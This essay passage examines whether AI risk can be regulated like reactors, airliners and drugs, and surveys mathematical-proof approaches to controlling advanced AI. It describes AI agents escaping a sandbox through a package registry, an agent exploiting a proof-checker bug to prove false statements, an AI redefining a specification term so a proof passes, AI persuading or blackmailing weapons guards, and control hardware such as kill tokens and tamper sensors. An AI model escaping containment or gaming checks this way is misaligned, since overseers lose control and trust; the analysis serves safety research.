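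The one-in-a-billion limit applies to one type of failure during one hour of flight, so it isn't necessarily stricter than Russell's figure. If each of the 100 types of failure were as likely as the rule allows, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would have about a one in 3,300 chance of a catastrophic system failure in that year. Passengers accept this risk partly because a crash kills a limited number of people.

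Engineers leave software faults out when they calculate the one-in-a-billion failure figure for an aircraft. Testing cannot confirm a failure rate that low, as NASA's Butler and Finelli showed, so regulators judge how rigorously the company developed the software. The usual standard, DO-178C, has five levels. At the top level, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, the developer must meet 71 objectives, and someone independent must check 30 of them. The developer has to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that exercise it, and show that the tests have tried every decision in the program. A supplement allows formal proofs in place of some of the testing but does not require them. Even software that meets the top level is not assigned a failure probability.

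So aviation gives Tegmark a precedent for binding standards with independent checks, but only a weak one for quantifying an AI model's risk. Aviation also shows how a careful process can fail. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down whenever a single sensor wrongly reported that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The software worked as Boeing's engineers had specified, but they had underestimated the hazard. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

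### What a drug company has to show

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a new drug works. Typically, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, then check whether chance alone could plausibly explain the difference in results.

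Under the usual statistical convention, a useless drug will look beneficial in about one trial in 40. The FDA traditionally wanted two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both only once in 1,600 attempts. If the trials are honest and well run, this puts a numerical limit on the chance that the FDA will approve a drug that does nothing, but it provides little information about rare harms.

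The numbers for safety are much less impressive. International guidance suggests that companies test a long-term medicine for a non-life-threatening condition on about 1,500 people before approval. If none of them suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in 500. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, when a further trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

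The FDA also does not hold every drug to the same level of risk. It weighs harm against benefit, and it will approve a chemotherapy drug with side effects that would be intolerable in a headache pill. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of drug companies having to "prove" safety, but the FDA's experts judge statistical evidence. The two want a much stricter rule for AI. Makers of powerful hardware would have to ensure that it could not run any code without a machine-checkable proof of compliance, so enforcement would be automatic and nobody would weigh benefits case by case.

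Drug law is a better precedent for Aguirre's demand that companies get a licence both before developing a system and before releasing it. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it gives a new drug to a person for the first time. It then usually tests the drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then a few thousand, so that few people are hurt if the drug proves dangerous early on.

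### Where AI differs

| | Reactors | Airliners | Drugs | Loss of control of a superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known ways to fail | Engineers can list most of them, with some bad surprises | Crash investigators have built up a long list | Chemistry and animal tests reveal some | Researchers have suggested several, but have no agreed list |
| Operating data | About 20,000 reactor-years | Tens of millions of flight hours a year | Thousands of trial patients, then perhaps millions of users | None, though weaker models supply some clues |
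| Independence of failures | Backup equipment helps, but one flood can disable it all | Good for hardware, poor for copies of the same software | One patient's reaction rarely affects another's | Poor, since copies share flaws and could cooperate |
| Reversibility | People can evacuate, but land may stay contaminated for decades | Regulators can ground a fleet | A company can withdraw a drug, too late for some patients | Possibly none |

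Critics of the analogy can draw support from this table, because regulators in the older industries got their numbers from experience. The aviation limit came from accident records, and reactors had been running for years before the 1975 study. They can argue that no industry in its early years could have supplied the one-in-a-hundred-million figure now asked of AI companies. On this view, a company could only guess, and the regulator might take the guess too seriously, as readers of the 1975 summary did. Even nuclear experts dispute very small probabilities. In a comment on the new reactor rules, Romney Duffey told the NRC that low accident frequencies are "unverifiable outside of human experience". The NRC disagreed and kept its categories.

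David van Weel, then a NATO official, raised a more practical objection in 2023, warning that rules based on the AI of the day would be obsolete within two years and would "probably inhibit innovation" (Fortune, 2023). He was not against regulation and wanted governments to act faster. His objection counts against rules that name particular techniques or tests, but a limit on the probability of disaster would not go out of date in the same way.

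The advocates reply that missing knowledge is a reason to wait. At the same event, Fortune reported, Russell asked the audience whether they would board an untested plane. He has also complained that AI executives "can neither justify nor improve" their own estimates of the risk. If a drug company told the FDA that its product was too new for anyone to know whether it was safe, the FDA would not approve it for sale. This part of the analogy holds up well without Russell's arithmetic, because regulators in all three industries require some form of evidence before they grant a licence.

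The older regimes, however, also consider the harm that waiting can do. The NRC compares nuclear power with other sources of electricity, and the FDA considers what will happen to patients who go without a drug. A fixed limit on the risk of losing control doesn't account for the diseases that a powerful AI might help to cure. Russell would presumably answer that no cure is worth a one-in-ten chance of extinction. That is hard to dispute, but the answer is less obvious if the chance is one in a million.

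It is also unclear how the waiting would end, because a company barred from building a system cannot collect operating data on it. Drug regulators solved this problem by allowing small trials. The officials who licensed the first reactors relied on strong buildings and distance to limit the harm from accidents they had failed to predict. AI developers could gather the evidence that critics say is missing in a similar way, if they could keep an experimental system where its worst failure would be survivable. Russell and Tegmark doubt that anyone could confine a superintelligence like this. If they are right, no trial would be safe, and the developer would need convincing evidence from the design itself before switching the system on.

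## How could a mathematical proof make powerful AI safe?

In September 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro published a plan for controlling an AI that might be much cleverer than its makers and hostile to them. The AI would have to prove mathematically that each program it writes obeys certain rules, and computers would run only programs with such proofs. The plan does not depend on giving the AI good motives. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

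### From a learned skill to a locked machine

The plan has three steps. First, an AI discovers how to do a task. Machine learning is good at this, but it leaves the knowledge inside a neural network that nobody can read. Next, an AI rewrites the knowledge as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. This step is one of the hardest, because it may mean extracting an ordinary program from a network. Finally, a global standard requires makers of powerful chips and operating systems to build products that run only such code.

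The computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the late 1990s for simpler guarantees, such as that a program never mistakes one type of data for another. To see how such a proof works, suppose an AI agent may spend at most £500 a month. A small program keeps a running total, which starts at zero. Whenever the agent requests a payment, the program calculates the new total and pays only if it is £500 or less. The total starts within the limit and no payment can take it over, so it stays within the limit after any number of requests, in any order.

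Programmers call a property like this an invariant because it holds at the start and every step preserves it. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes an invariant as the usual form of a safety proof. Testers could never try every possible sequence of requests, but the argument above covers them all in a few lines.

A proof is little use if someone can run a different program, so Tegmark and Omohundro also want to control the hardware that programs run on. They call hardware "provably compliant" if it provably meets a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the right key, an aircraft that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most advanced AI) that will not run code without a proof. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a rule before it allows an action. They adapted the idea from blockchains,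 where software called a smart contract automatically releases a payment once certain conditions are met. "Meta-contracts" would control who could change the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

They illustrate the whole system with a terrorist group that would have to defeat several safeguards to design and spread a deadly virus using AI. The design software would not release a virus design without a proof that the virus was safe for humans, and the chips would not run design software that lacked a certificate. If the group obtained a design anyway, the DNA synthesis machine would not make the virus and the drones would not fly.

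The same hardware could give an AI system an expiry date or confine it to one place. Tegmark and Omohundro credit Aguirre with the idea of a chip that would need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, so a regulator could stop an AI by withholding the tokens. They would first secure nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

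### Why a simple program can check a difficult proof

A formal proof can be much easier to check than to find, just as it is easier to check that 83 times 97 makes 8,051 than to find those two factors. Finding a proof can be extremely hard because it is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. A checker only has to confirm that each line of the finished proof follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath system that is 300 lines of Python and whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

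They expect AI to search for proofs, partly by breaking problems into parts. A proof 40 symbols long, with two possible values for each symbol, is one of about a trillion possible strings. If an AI can split the proof into two independent halves, it has only about two million strings to search. Their optimism about automated proof has held up well. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checkable proofs.

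In this scheme an AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker, and even a checker written by people can have bugs. Kang and Kim report that the makers of Lean, a popular proof checker, recently fixed several bugs that AI systems helped to find. An OpenAI agent found two ways to use one of them to prove a false statement. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an AI that knew of such a bug could have "proved" that any program was safe. Kang and Kim suggest running the proof through a second, independent checker, or keeping the core of the checker small enough for people to inspect. The bugs are a reason to require these precautions when the author of the proof may be an adversary.

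### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that this may be the only guaranteed way to control AGI goes like this:

1. A computer has a finite number of possible states. If there is no proof that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe.
2. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way.
3. If the AI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit what it finds.
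4. A clever adversary can also manipulate people's beliefs and fake the evidence for them. Only a proof is completely trustworthy, so people need to have one and check it.

They base step 1 on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. For a finite machine, the argument is more direct, because listing every state the machine can reach and confirming that none is unsafe would itself be a proof.

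But nobody could write out such a list for a real computer. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a laptop has many billions of bits. Sometimes there is a shortcut, like the invariant in the spending program, but the argument doesn't guarantee that one exists. So a system might be safe even though the shortest proof of its safety is too long for anyone to find. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without an explicit proof, but they object that people would then have to make decisions without a guarantee.

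Step 2 has a similar weakness, since the attacker also has to search. A lock with a 256-bit secret key has a flaw in the sense that a lucky guess will open it, but an AI that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would almost certainly not find the right one before the stars burned out. The AI might discover a mathematical shortcut, because cryptographers mostly assume, without proof, that their systems have none. The plan itself depends partly on such assumptions, as well as on proofs, because a provable contract may have to check cryptographic signatures.

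A proof also covers only the system that the programmer modelled. Suppose the agent with the £500 limit asks to pay someone minus £1,000. The program subtracts £1,000 from its total, but the bank ignores the invalid request. The agent can now spend £1,500 before the total reaches £500. The total stays within the limit, as proved, but it no longer equals the money spent. A programmer who anticipated this would ban negative payments, but it is hard to anticipate every such problem.

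The argument gives strong reasons to think that proof is the best evidence that a system is safe against a capable adversary. It does not show that every unproved system will fail, or that a proved system will be safe in conditions that the proof's formal model leaves out.

### Adding a model of the world

Many of the dangers that worry the advocates lie outside the computer. Rules about a program's inputs and outputs, such as "pay only if there is a valid signature", require little knowledge of the outside world, but a rule against poisoning people requires a good deal of knowledge about poisons and people. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore added a world model when they set out guaranteed safe AI in 2024.

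| Part | Its job | A weak version | An ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | To predict what will happen if the AI acts in a certain way | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A model proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | To define which outcomes are acceptable | The intuitions of a panel of human judges | A formal statement of everything people want |
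| Verifier | To establish whether the AI meets the specification, according to the model | An estimate of the risk that improves with more computing | A proof |

For an AI that proposes new medicines, the world model might predict how a molecule will affect the body, the specification might limit the chance of serious harm to one in 5,000, and the verifier would check whether a molecule meets that limit. Suppose scientists have two world models. The one they think 90 per cent likely to be right puts the risk at one in a million, and the other puts it at one in 1,000. The average, weighted by their confidence in each model, is about one in 10,000, so the molecule passes. If they do not trust their 90 per cent estimate, they can require the molecule to pass under both models, and it fails. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that can handle both kinds of uncertainty, and they recommend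 erring on the side of caution where feasible.

Human behaviour is especially hard to predict exactly, so they suggest that the model include a range of things a person might do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. A wider range gives a stronger guarantee but makes the system less useful. For example, to be proved safe even if any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car would have to crawl past every busy pavement.

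The 2023 paper treated probability as a topic for further research, including how to prove that bad outcomes "have probabilities below specified limits". Dalrymple and colleagues included such limits in their definition, along with estimates that improve with more computing. Such an estimate is a much weaker guarantee than a limit, because it may be badly wrong when a regulator has to decide, even if it would eventually be right. For a catastrophic risk, the regulator would also need to know how large the error could be.

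### Who can write down what "harm" means?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so a formal rule would need a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that would require extracting beliefs from a network that nobody can interpret. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

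The framework allows for partial answers. Engineers already write precise safety rules for medical devices and for robots that must avoid collisions. For broader rules, a specification could combine formal logic with a trained network that recognises human concepts, but any flaw in the network would also be a flaw in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues add that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the system gains nothing by pushing further in the same direction.

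Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with rules that are easier to specify. One is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This rule is simple to state, yet programmers keep finding security holes in basic software. Closing those holes would be valuable even if nobody ever defined harm, because it would make it harder for criminals or a rogue AI to steal and misuse powerful systems. But it would not stop an AI from persuading people to give it access. Tegmark and Omohundro warn in the 2023 paper that AI may persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard nuclear weapons.

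Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter on her defence raised the same problem, asking how anyone would specify that an AI will not exploit human psychology. In a model where a persuaded person might do anything, no message is provably safe. The commenter also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if developers limited such an AI to tasks they could formally verify.

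### Can anyone model a human body?

Andrew Dickson wrote a long critique of these proposals in 2024, one of the two that Ammann considers most substantive. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the gravest threats from AI involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can describe so precisely. For example, engineers used formal verification on computer hardware for the Perseverance Mars rover, but they proved only that the design was free of certain errors, not that the rover would land safely.

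Proving that a new virus is harmless would require knowing what it does inside a person, which is far beyond what biologists can simulate. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and this was among the most advanced work of its kind. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A simulation would also require data on the body's starting condition. When Google scientists mapped one cubic millimetre of a human brain in 2024, about a millionth of the whole brain, the data took up 1.4 million gigabytes. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the proposals would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

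Dickson attacked, among other things, the idea of reducing failures to zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 framework does not depend on this, since a specification can allow for some probability of harm. That is correct, although Dickson's description fits much of the 2023 paper. But an upper limit on the probability also requires a trustworthy model. If scientists do not know what a virus will do, they may not know how likely it is to be dangerous either.

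Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complicated to model, and gave three answers.

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model produces only a weak guarantee. This is honest, but the guarantee may be too weak to permit anything useful.
- An AI would have to predict the world well to carry out a complicated plan against humanity. If such an AI can exist, then sufficiently accurate models can too. But the two sides need different models. An attacker has to understand one plan that works, whereas the defender's model has to cover every plan that might.
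- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly. This is their best answer, though it is an argument for writing assumptions down and does not make a proof any easier to find.

A DNA synthesiser could partly avoid the problem by making only sequences from a list that biologists already know to be harmless. Nobody would then need to simulate a body. But researchers who wanted to make something new, such as a medicine, would need another way to get permission.

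### Tampering with the hardware

A proof about a machine's design may no longer describe the machine if an attacker can open it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone adds a tiny hidden component to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the component, which eventually opens a back door. A buyer could have a flawless proof about the design and no easy way to discover that the chip differed from it.

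They propose sensors that detect changes in conditions such as temperature, radiation and pressure, and a chip that erases its secret keys when it senses an intruder. A laboratory might likewise destroy its dangerous samples if it detects a break-in. They concede that this creates a new weakness, because an enemy who only wants to cause disruption can set off the alarm on purpose. The sensors also need protection from hackers. A determined attacker can probably destroy any device, so they want networks of machines that keep working when some fail.

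Physical security would be less certain than a proof about a program, because it would depend on inspections, trusted factories and a list of the attacks that the designers had considered. Inspectors could limit the risk, but they would have to inspect repeatedly.

### What if rivals ignore the rules?

The plan also needs almost everyone to take part. Tegmark and Omohundro write that somebody leaked one of Meta's language models within a week after the company shared it with researchers, and that a hacker soon altered another model to give it the goal of destroying humanity. The altered model was far too weak to try, but a stronger one might not be.

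The campaign's supporters want rules for hardware as well as for developers, because a leaked model would be useless to someone whose chips wouldn't run it. Chips are also easier to control than software, since anyone can copy software but few factories can make the most advanced chips. However, the world already contains millions of powerful chips that will run anything, and a government that rejected the standard could keep making them. The token scheme also has a political problem, because whoever issued the tokens could use them to shut down a competitor's AI.

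Hatfield-Dodds doubted that companies would accept the competitive disadvantage. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he called it "uncompetitive" as a substitute for generally capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of speed, because they think neural networks are better than other programs at learning but not at running what they have learned. A computer would need to check each program's proof only once. If they are wrong about speed, a company that limited itself to verified software would fall behind one that did not, and only a law that applied to both could solve the problem.

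### What the 2026 theorems rule out

Some critics think the project is mathematically impossible. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and that where human survival is at stake there is "no such thing as partial safety". But he accepted that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses can be verified. Three papers published in 2026 describe the limits of verification more precisely.

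In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI and decides which of them may run. The only rule is that a program must never perform one forbidden action, such as opening a safe. He may take as long as he likes, but he must have evidence that a machine can check.

A program might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have found no such number below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture that none exists. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so the gatekeeper cannot approve it without settling whether it is. The safety of other programs can depend on other unsolved problems. A method that could approve every safe program and no unsafe one could also identify every computation that never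 stops, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that no method can do that.

An AI could even write a safe program that a particular reliable gatekeeper can't approve. The program searches for evidence that would make this gatekeeper approve it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would eventually find it and open the safe, so a gatekeeper that never makes a mistake can never approve the program. The program therefore searches forever and does nothing else, which makes it safe. Pérez-Acle proves that every reliable set of rules fails to approve some safe program about as long as the rules themselves.

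A time limit helps less than one might expect. If programs may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one for an hour in a sealed environment and see what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) makes a related claim about individual decisions. He measures the complexity of a decision, together with the situation and the rule, by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. According to his theorem, beyond some level of complexity, no fixed system can prove the combined statement that a decision follows the rule and is more complex than that level. He concludes that no system can certify all the complex decisions that follow the rules.

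This second claim does not follow. The difficulty is in proving that something is complex, and a safety inspector does not need to prove that. Suppose a car must never choose a speed above 50 kilometres an hour. A checker can compare the chosen speed with 50, however complicated the street is. Hasan's own recommendation, that each decision should come with a proof, fits the advocates' plan quite well.

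### What they leave open

A checker can keep out every dangerous program by rejecting any program that comes without a proof of safety, though it will also reject some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle counts proof-carrying code among the methods that work this way. Another, the eBPF verifier, is already widely used, and admits extensions to the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe.

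The drawback is that the gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens in very small artificial systems, using a crude rule that rejected any program containing the forbidden action, even in a part that would never run. The rule accepted 72 per cent of the safe systems with three possible states, but only 47 per cent of those with five. A more careful checker would do better. When he tested every valid program of up to four instructions in a simple language, checkable evidence settled whether the program was safe in 98 per cent of cases, with no errors.

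He also generated 2.2 million programs at random, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each one for 128 steps exposed every unsafe program whose behaviour he could establish. The hard cases come mainly from an adversary who designs programs to cause trouble. This is a problem for anyone who relies on testing, because the advocates are worried about this kind of adversary. A gatekeeper who requires proofs can reject any program that comes without one.

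Kang and Kim reach the same conclusion from the theory. Turing's theorem says that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but someone could still prove that a particular program is safe, just as mathematicians can prove particular theorems although no procedure can decide every mathematical question. Pérez-Acle shows that infinitely many safe programs have no proof of safety in a given system of axioms. A better AI can find more of the proofs that exist, but it cannot remove this limit.

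Kang and Kim advise engineers to design a system that contains an AI agent so that the system is proved safe before anyone switches it on. They use the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a warning. OpenAI had tested the sealed environment meant to contain its agents, but the agents got out through a registry, a service for downloading software packages, which they could also use to send requests to other servers. In its tests, OpenAI had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same description would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

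## Can neural networks be turned into programs that can be verified?

Tegmark and Omohundro predict that the powerful AI systems people eventually rely on "will generally not be neural networks" but verified code that networks helped to discover. They do not expect anyone to prove that a large neural network is safe. If nobody can turn what a network has learned into such code, the AI itself would remain a black box, though their plan could still put verified locks on weapons and laboratories.

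They still want neural networks to do the learning, because a training process can adjust each number in the network slightly and calculate whether the answers get better. A Python program can't be improved this way, since changing one character usually breaks it, and there are far too many possible programs to try them all.

Every trained network is already a program in the trivial sense that it is a very long list of multiplications and additions. The plan requires a program short and orderly enough to reason about, and such a program may not exist for every skill.

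Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a language model could write what it knows as code, as a physicist can write down the laws of motion without knowing how their own brain works. They worry that an AI able to explain all of its knowledge this way would already be an AGI, so the method might arrive too late. As an alternative, they propose that a second AI examine the trained network and work out its algorithm. This would be a form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of trained networks.

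### Extracting a program from a small network

Tegmark's group at MIT tried the second approach on a small scale. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) described MIPS, a system that trains a network on examples and then converts it into Python without human help. They called it a "modest first step". Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, helped fund the work.

They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as a memory, known as the hidden state. If xᵢ is the item the network has just read, hᵢ is its hidden state afterwards and yᵢ is its output, then

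hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

MIPS has to find readable formulas for f and g. It does so in four steps.

1. **Train a network.** MIPS looks for the smallest network that makes no mistakes on a large test, since a small network is usually easier to understand.
2. **Simplify it.** Many different sets of numbers make a network behave identically, just as a map shows the same country whichever way up it is. MIPS converts the network to a standard form and rounds any number that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
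3. **Make the hidden states discrete.** In principle a hidden state can take any value, but on simple tasks the values bunch together. If they are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, and MIPS can treat the states as the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. **Fit a formula.** The functions f and g are now lookup tables. MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces each table and puts the formulas into a Python template.

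The second step, simplification, can make a large difference. Without it, MIPS turned a network that added up the last five numbers in a list into a program full of constants such as 198 and 483, in which most variables depended on several others. With it, MIPS produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

### How the network learned to carry

Binary addition illustrates the whole method. The network reads the two numbers one pair of digits at a time, from right to left. When Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 of its hidden states, they found four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, so MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling them 00, 01, 10 and 11, and kept the labels that gave the shortest program.

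One bit turned out to be the digit to write down and the other was the carry. In the resulting program, the digit is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs (the two digits and the previous carry) are 1. The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program does this:

| Column | Previous carry | Digits | Digit written | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
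| Ones | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

The written digits, read from the bottom up, are 100, which is binary for 4. The network had learned, from examples alone, the column addition that children learn at school. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, not just those in the tests. They had to do this part by hand.

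### Why the method stayed small

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks in early 2024, and it solved 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The comparison is now dated, and the two systems worked from different information. GPT-4 Turbo saw two short lists from each task and had three attempts to guess the rule, whereas MIPS had a network that had already mastered the task. The team had also discarded any task that its networks could not learn perfectly. The 52 per cent success rate therefore measures how often MIPS could extract an algorithm that a tiny network had certainly learned.

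Some of the failures came from noise. In one task the hidden states were almost discrete, but a few entries in the lookup table were wrong, so no simple formula fitted the whole table. A person could have ignored the bad entries and seen the pattern. In other tasks, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information on a continuous scale, so there were no discrete states to find. Michaud and colleagues thought both problems could probably be reduced.

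Labelling the clusters would be harder to scale up. Two bits allow 24 labellings, three bits allow 40,320 and four bits allow about 21 trillion. A large language model represents each word with thousands of numbers, so trying every labelling would be infeasible even if those numbers encoded neat bits.

### Has anyone done it with a larger network?

Researchers have moved on from recurrent networks to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, but they still work mostly with small ones. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes simple programs extracted from transformers that had each learned one artificial task. It leaves open whether language models, which learn many tasks, contain similar programs. The programs in *Weights to Code* (2026) come from a "Discrete Transformer", a special design rather than an ordinary language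 model.

Other researchers leave the network as it is and try to prove something about it, such as a minimum level of accuracy. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), these methods also work only on small models so far, because the proofs are hard to scale.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, got further with a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but only for one small decision, whether to close a quotation with a single or a double mark. Somani first had to rebuild the network, replacing some of its arithmetic with simpler operations and part of its attention mechanism, which selects the earlier words to use, with a short program. Somani could then prove that a circuit with three connections chose the right mark for each of 1,280 prompts, even if the numbers near its output changed slightly. Ordinary testing could have checked the 1,280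 answers, but not every such change.

The method does not transfer easily even to a very similar task. Choosing the right closing bracket requires the same algorithm with different characters, but no circuit did this perfectly until Somani kept all 144 of the network's attention heads (the units that do the selecting). "At scale, we find we must build the object we can verify," Somani wrote. The proof does not apply to the original network.

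An earlier experiment in the same work shows a risk of reading a network instead of proving things about it. Somani put a readable program into a network of about 8,000 numbers, then retrained the network to recover its performance. It recovered by routing its calculations around the program, so an inspector who read the program would have learned nothing about how the network reached its answers.

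### Can AI read the weights?

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that powerful AI would eventually take over this work, and in November 2026 a team at Britain's Alan Turing Institute published results that at first seem to support that hope. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the 20,486 numbers, or weights, of a network that plays a simple version of the computer game Breakout. The models were not allowed to run the network. Within about six minutes, each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

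But Astra had written that network rather than trained it, apparently by devising a strategy and translating it into weights. Only 815 weights were nonzero, and the units acted like on/off switches. The two models were therefore recovering a program that another AI had put there. A normally trained network uses nearly all of its weights, and any tidy algorithm it has is spread among them.

When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could work out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did. It did better at spotting that something was wrong. In all ten runs it picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, though it never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour.

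They also tested a skill that is hard to reduce to rules, recognising handwritten digits. Astra had to write the weights of a network for this without seeing any of the images, using its own ideas about strokes and loops. Its networks were right 50 per cent of the time on average, compared with 97 per cent for a network of the same size trained on 60,000 images. This suggests that much of what a network learns about untidy data is missing from the rules an expert would write down. It doesn't prove that no short program can read handwriting, because Astra might have done better with the images.

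In 2026, Singapore again convened more than 100 experts to agree on research priorities. They still judged that these methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

### Writing the code and the proof together

AI has advanced much faster at the other approach, writing verified code directly. Tegmark and 12 co-authors call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a programmer describes a program in everyday language and accepts what the AI writes. In vericoding, the AI receives a formal specification and must produce a program and a machine-checkable proof that the program meets it.

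*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 specifications written in Dafny, Verus (which checks Rust programs) or Lean (which mathematicians also use). One specification, for binary addition, requires the output to be a string of zeros and ones that represents the sum of the two inputs. The AI may use any method, as long as it can prove that the method always works.

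| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications collected | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
| Specifications in the main test | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Solved by at least one of nine AI models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Solved by the best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |

Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, whereas in Lean the AI has to supply more of them. Bursuc and colleagues also suspected that the models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics rather than software. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

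The Lean result was out of date within a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5 per cent of these in 2025, and GPT-5.4 solved 95 per cent. Under the old conditions, with its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved only 24.6 per cent, so the gain came mostly from letting it reason, search a library of known theorems, and build on its failed attempts over as many as 50 rounds. Yao considers the benchmark nearly saturated and warns that GPT-5.4 may have met some of the tasks in training.

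Harder tests have had similar results. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) used 100 tasks from existing projects, including compilers and circuit libraries. Several AI models solved all of them, but some of the proofs relied on steps that the projects had left unproved, or on other assumptions that a strict checker would reject. Under stricter rules, the best score was 96. In a separate project, GPT-6 Astra completed a proof of about 28,600 lines with some strategic guidance from a person.

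### Was the 2023 forecast right?

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI could not yet prove everything their plan required, but that "trends suggest that it soon will". They were right about mathematics. Lwin reports that Claude Opus 5 wrote accepted proofs for all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection drawn from a hard university competition, at an average cost of $4.72 each. The best system that Bursuc and colleagues cited in August 2025 had solved a little over half.

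The forecast has also held up for small and medium-sized programs, provided that someone supplies the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of that step, with help from AI. Specifications are easy to get wrong even for simple programs. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent had been badly translated from another language. If the specification for binary addition required only that the output consist of zeros and ones, a program that always answered 0 would pass with a valid proof.

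An AI can also change what a specification means without altering its text. Lwin gives the example of a theorem that a certain number is the greatest in a set. If the AI redefines "greatest" to mean only that the number belongs to the set, the theorem looks the same but becomes much easier to prove. Lwin's system checks for such redefinitions and has a second AI review every proof.

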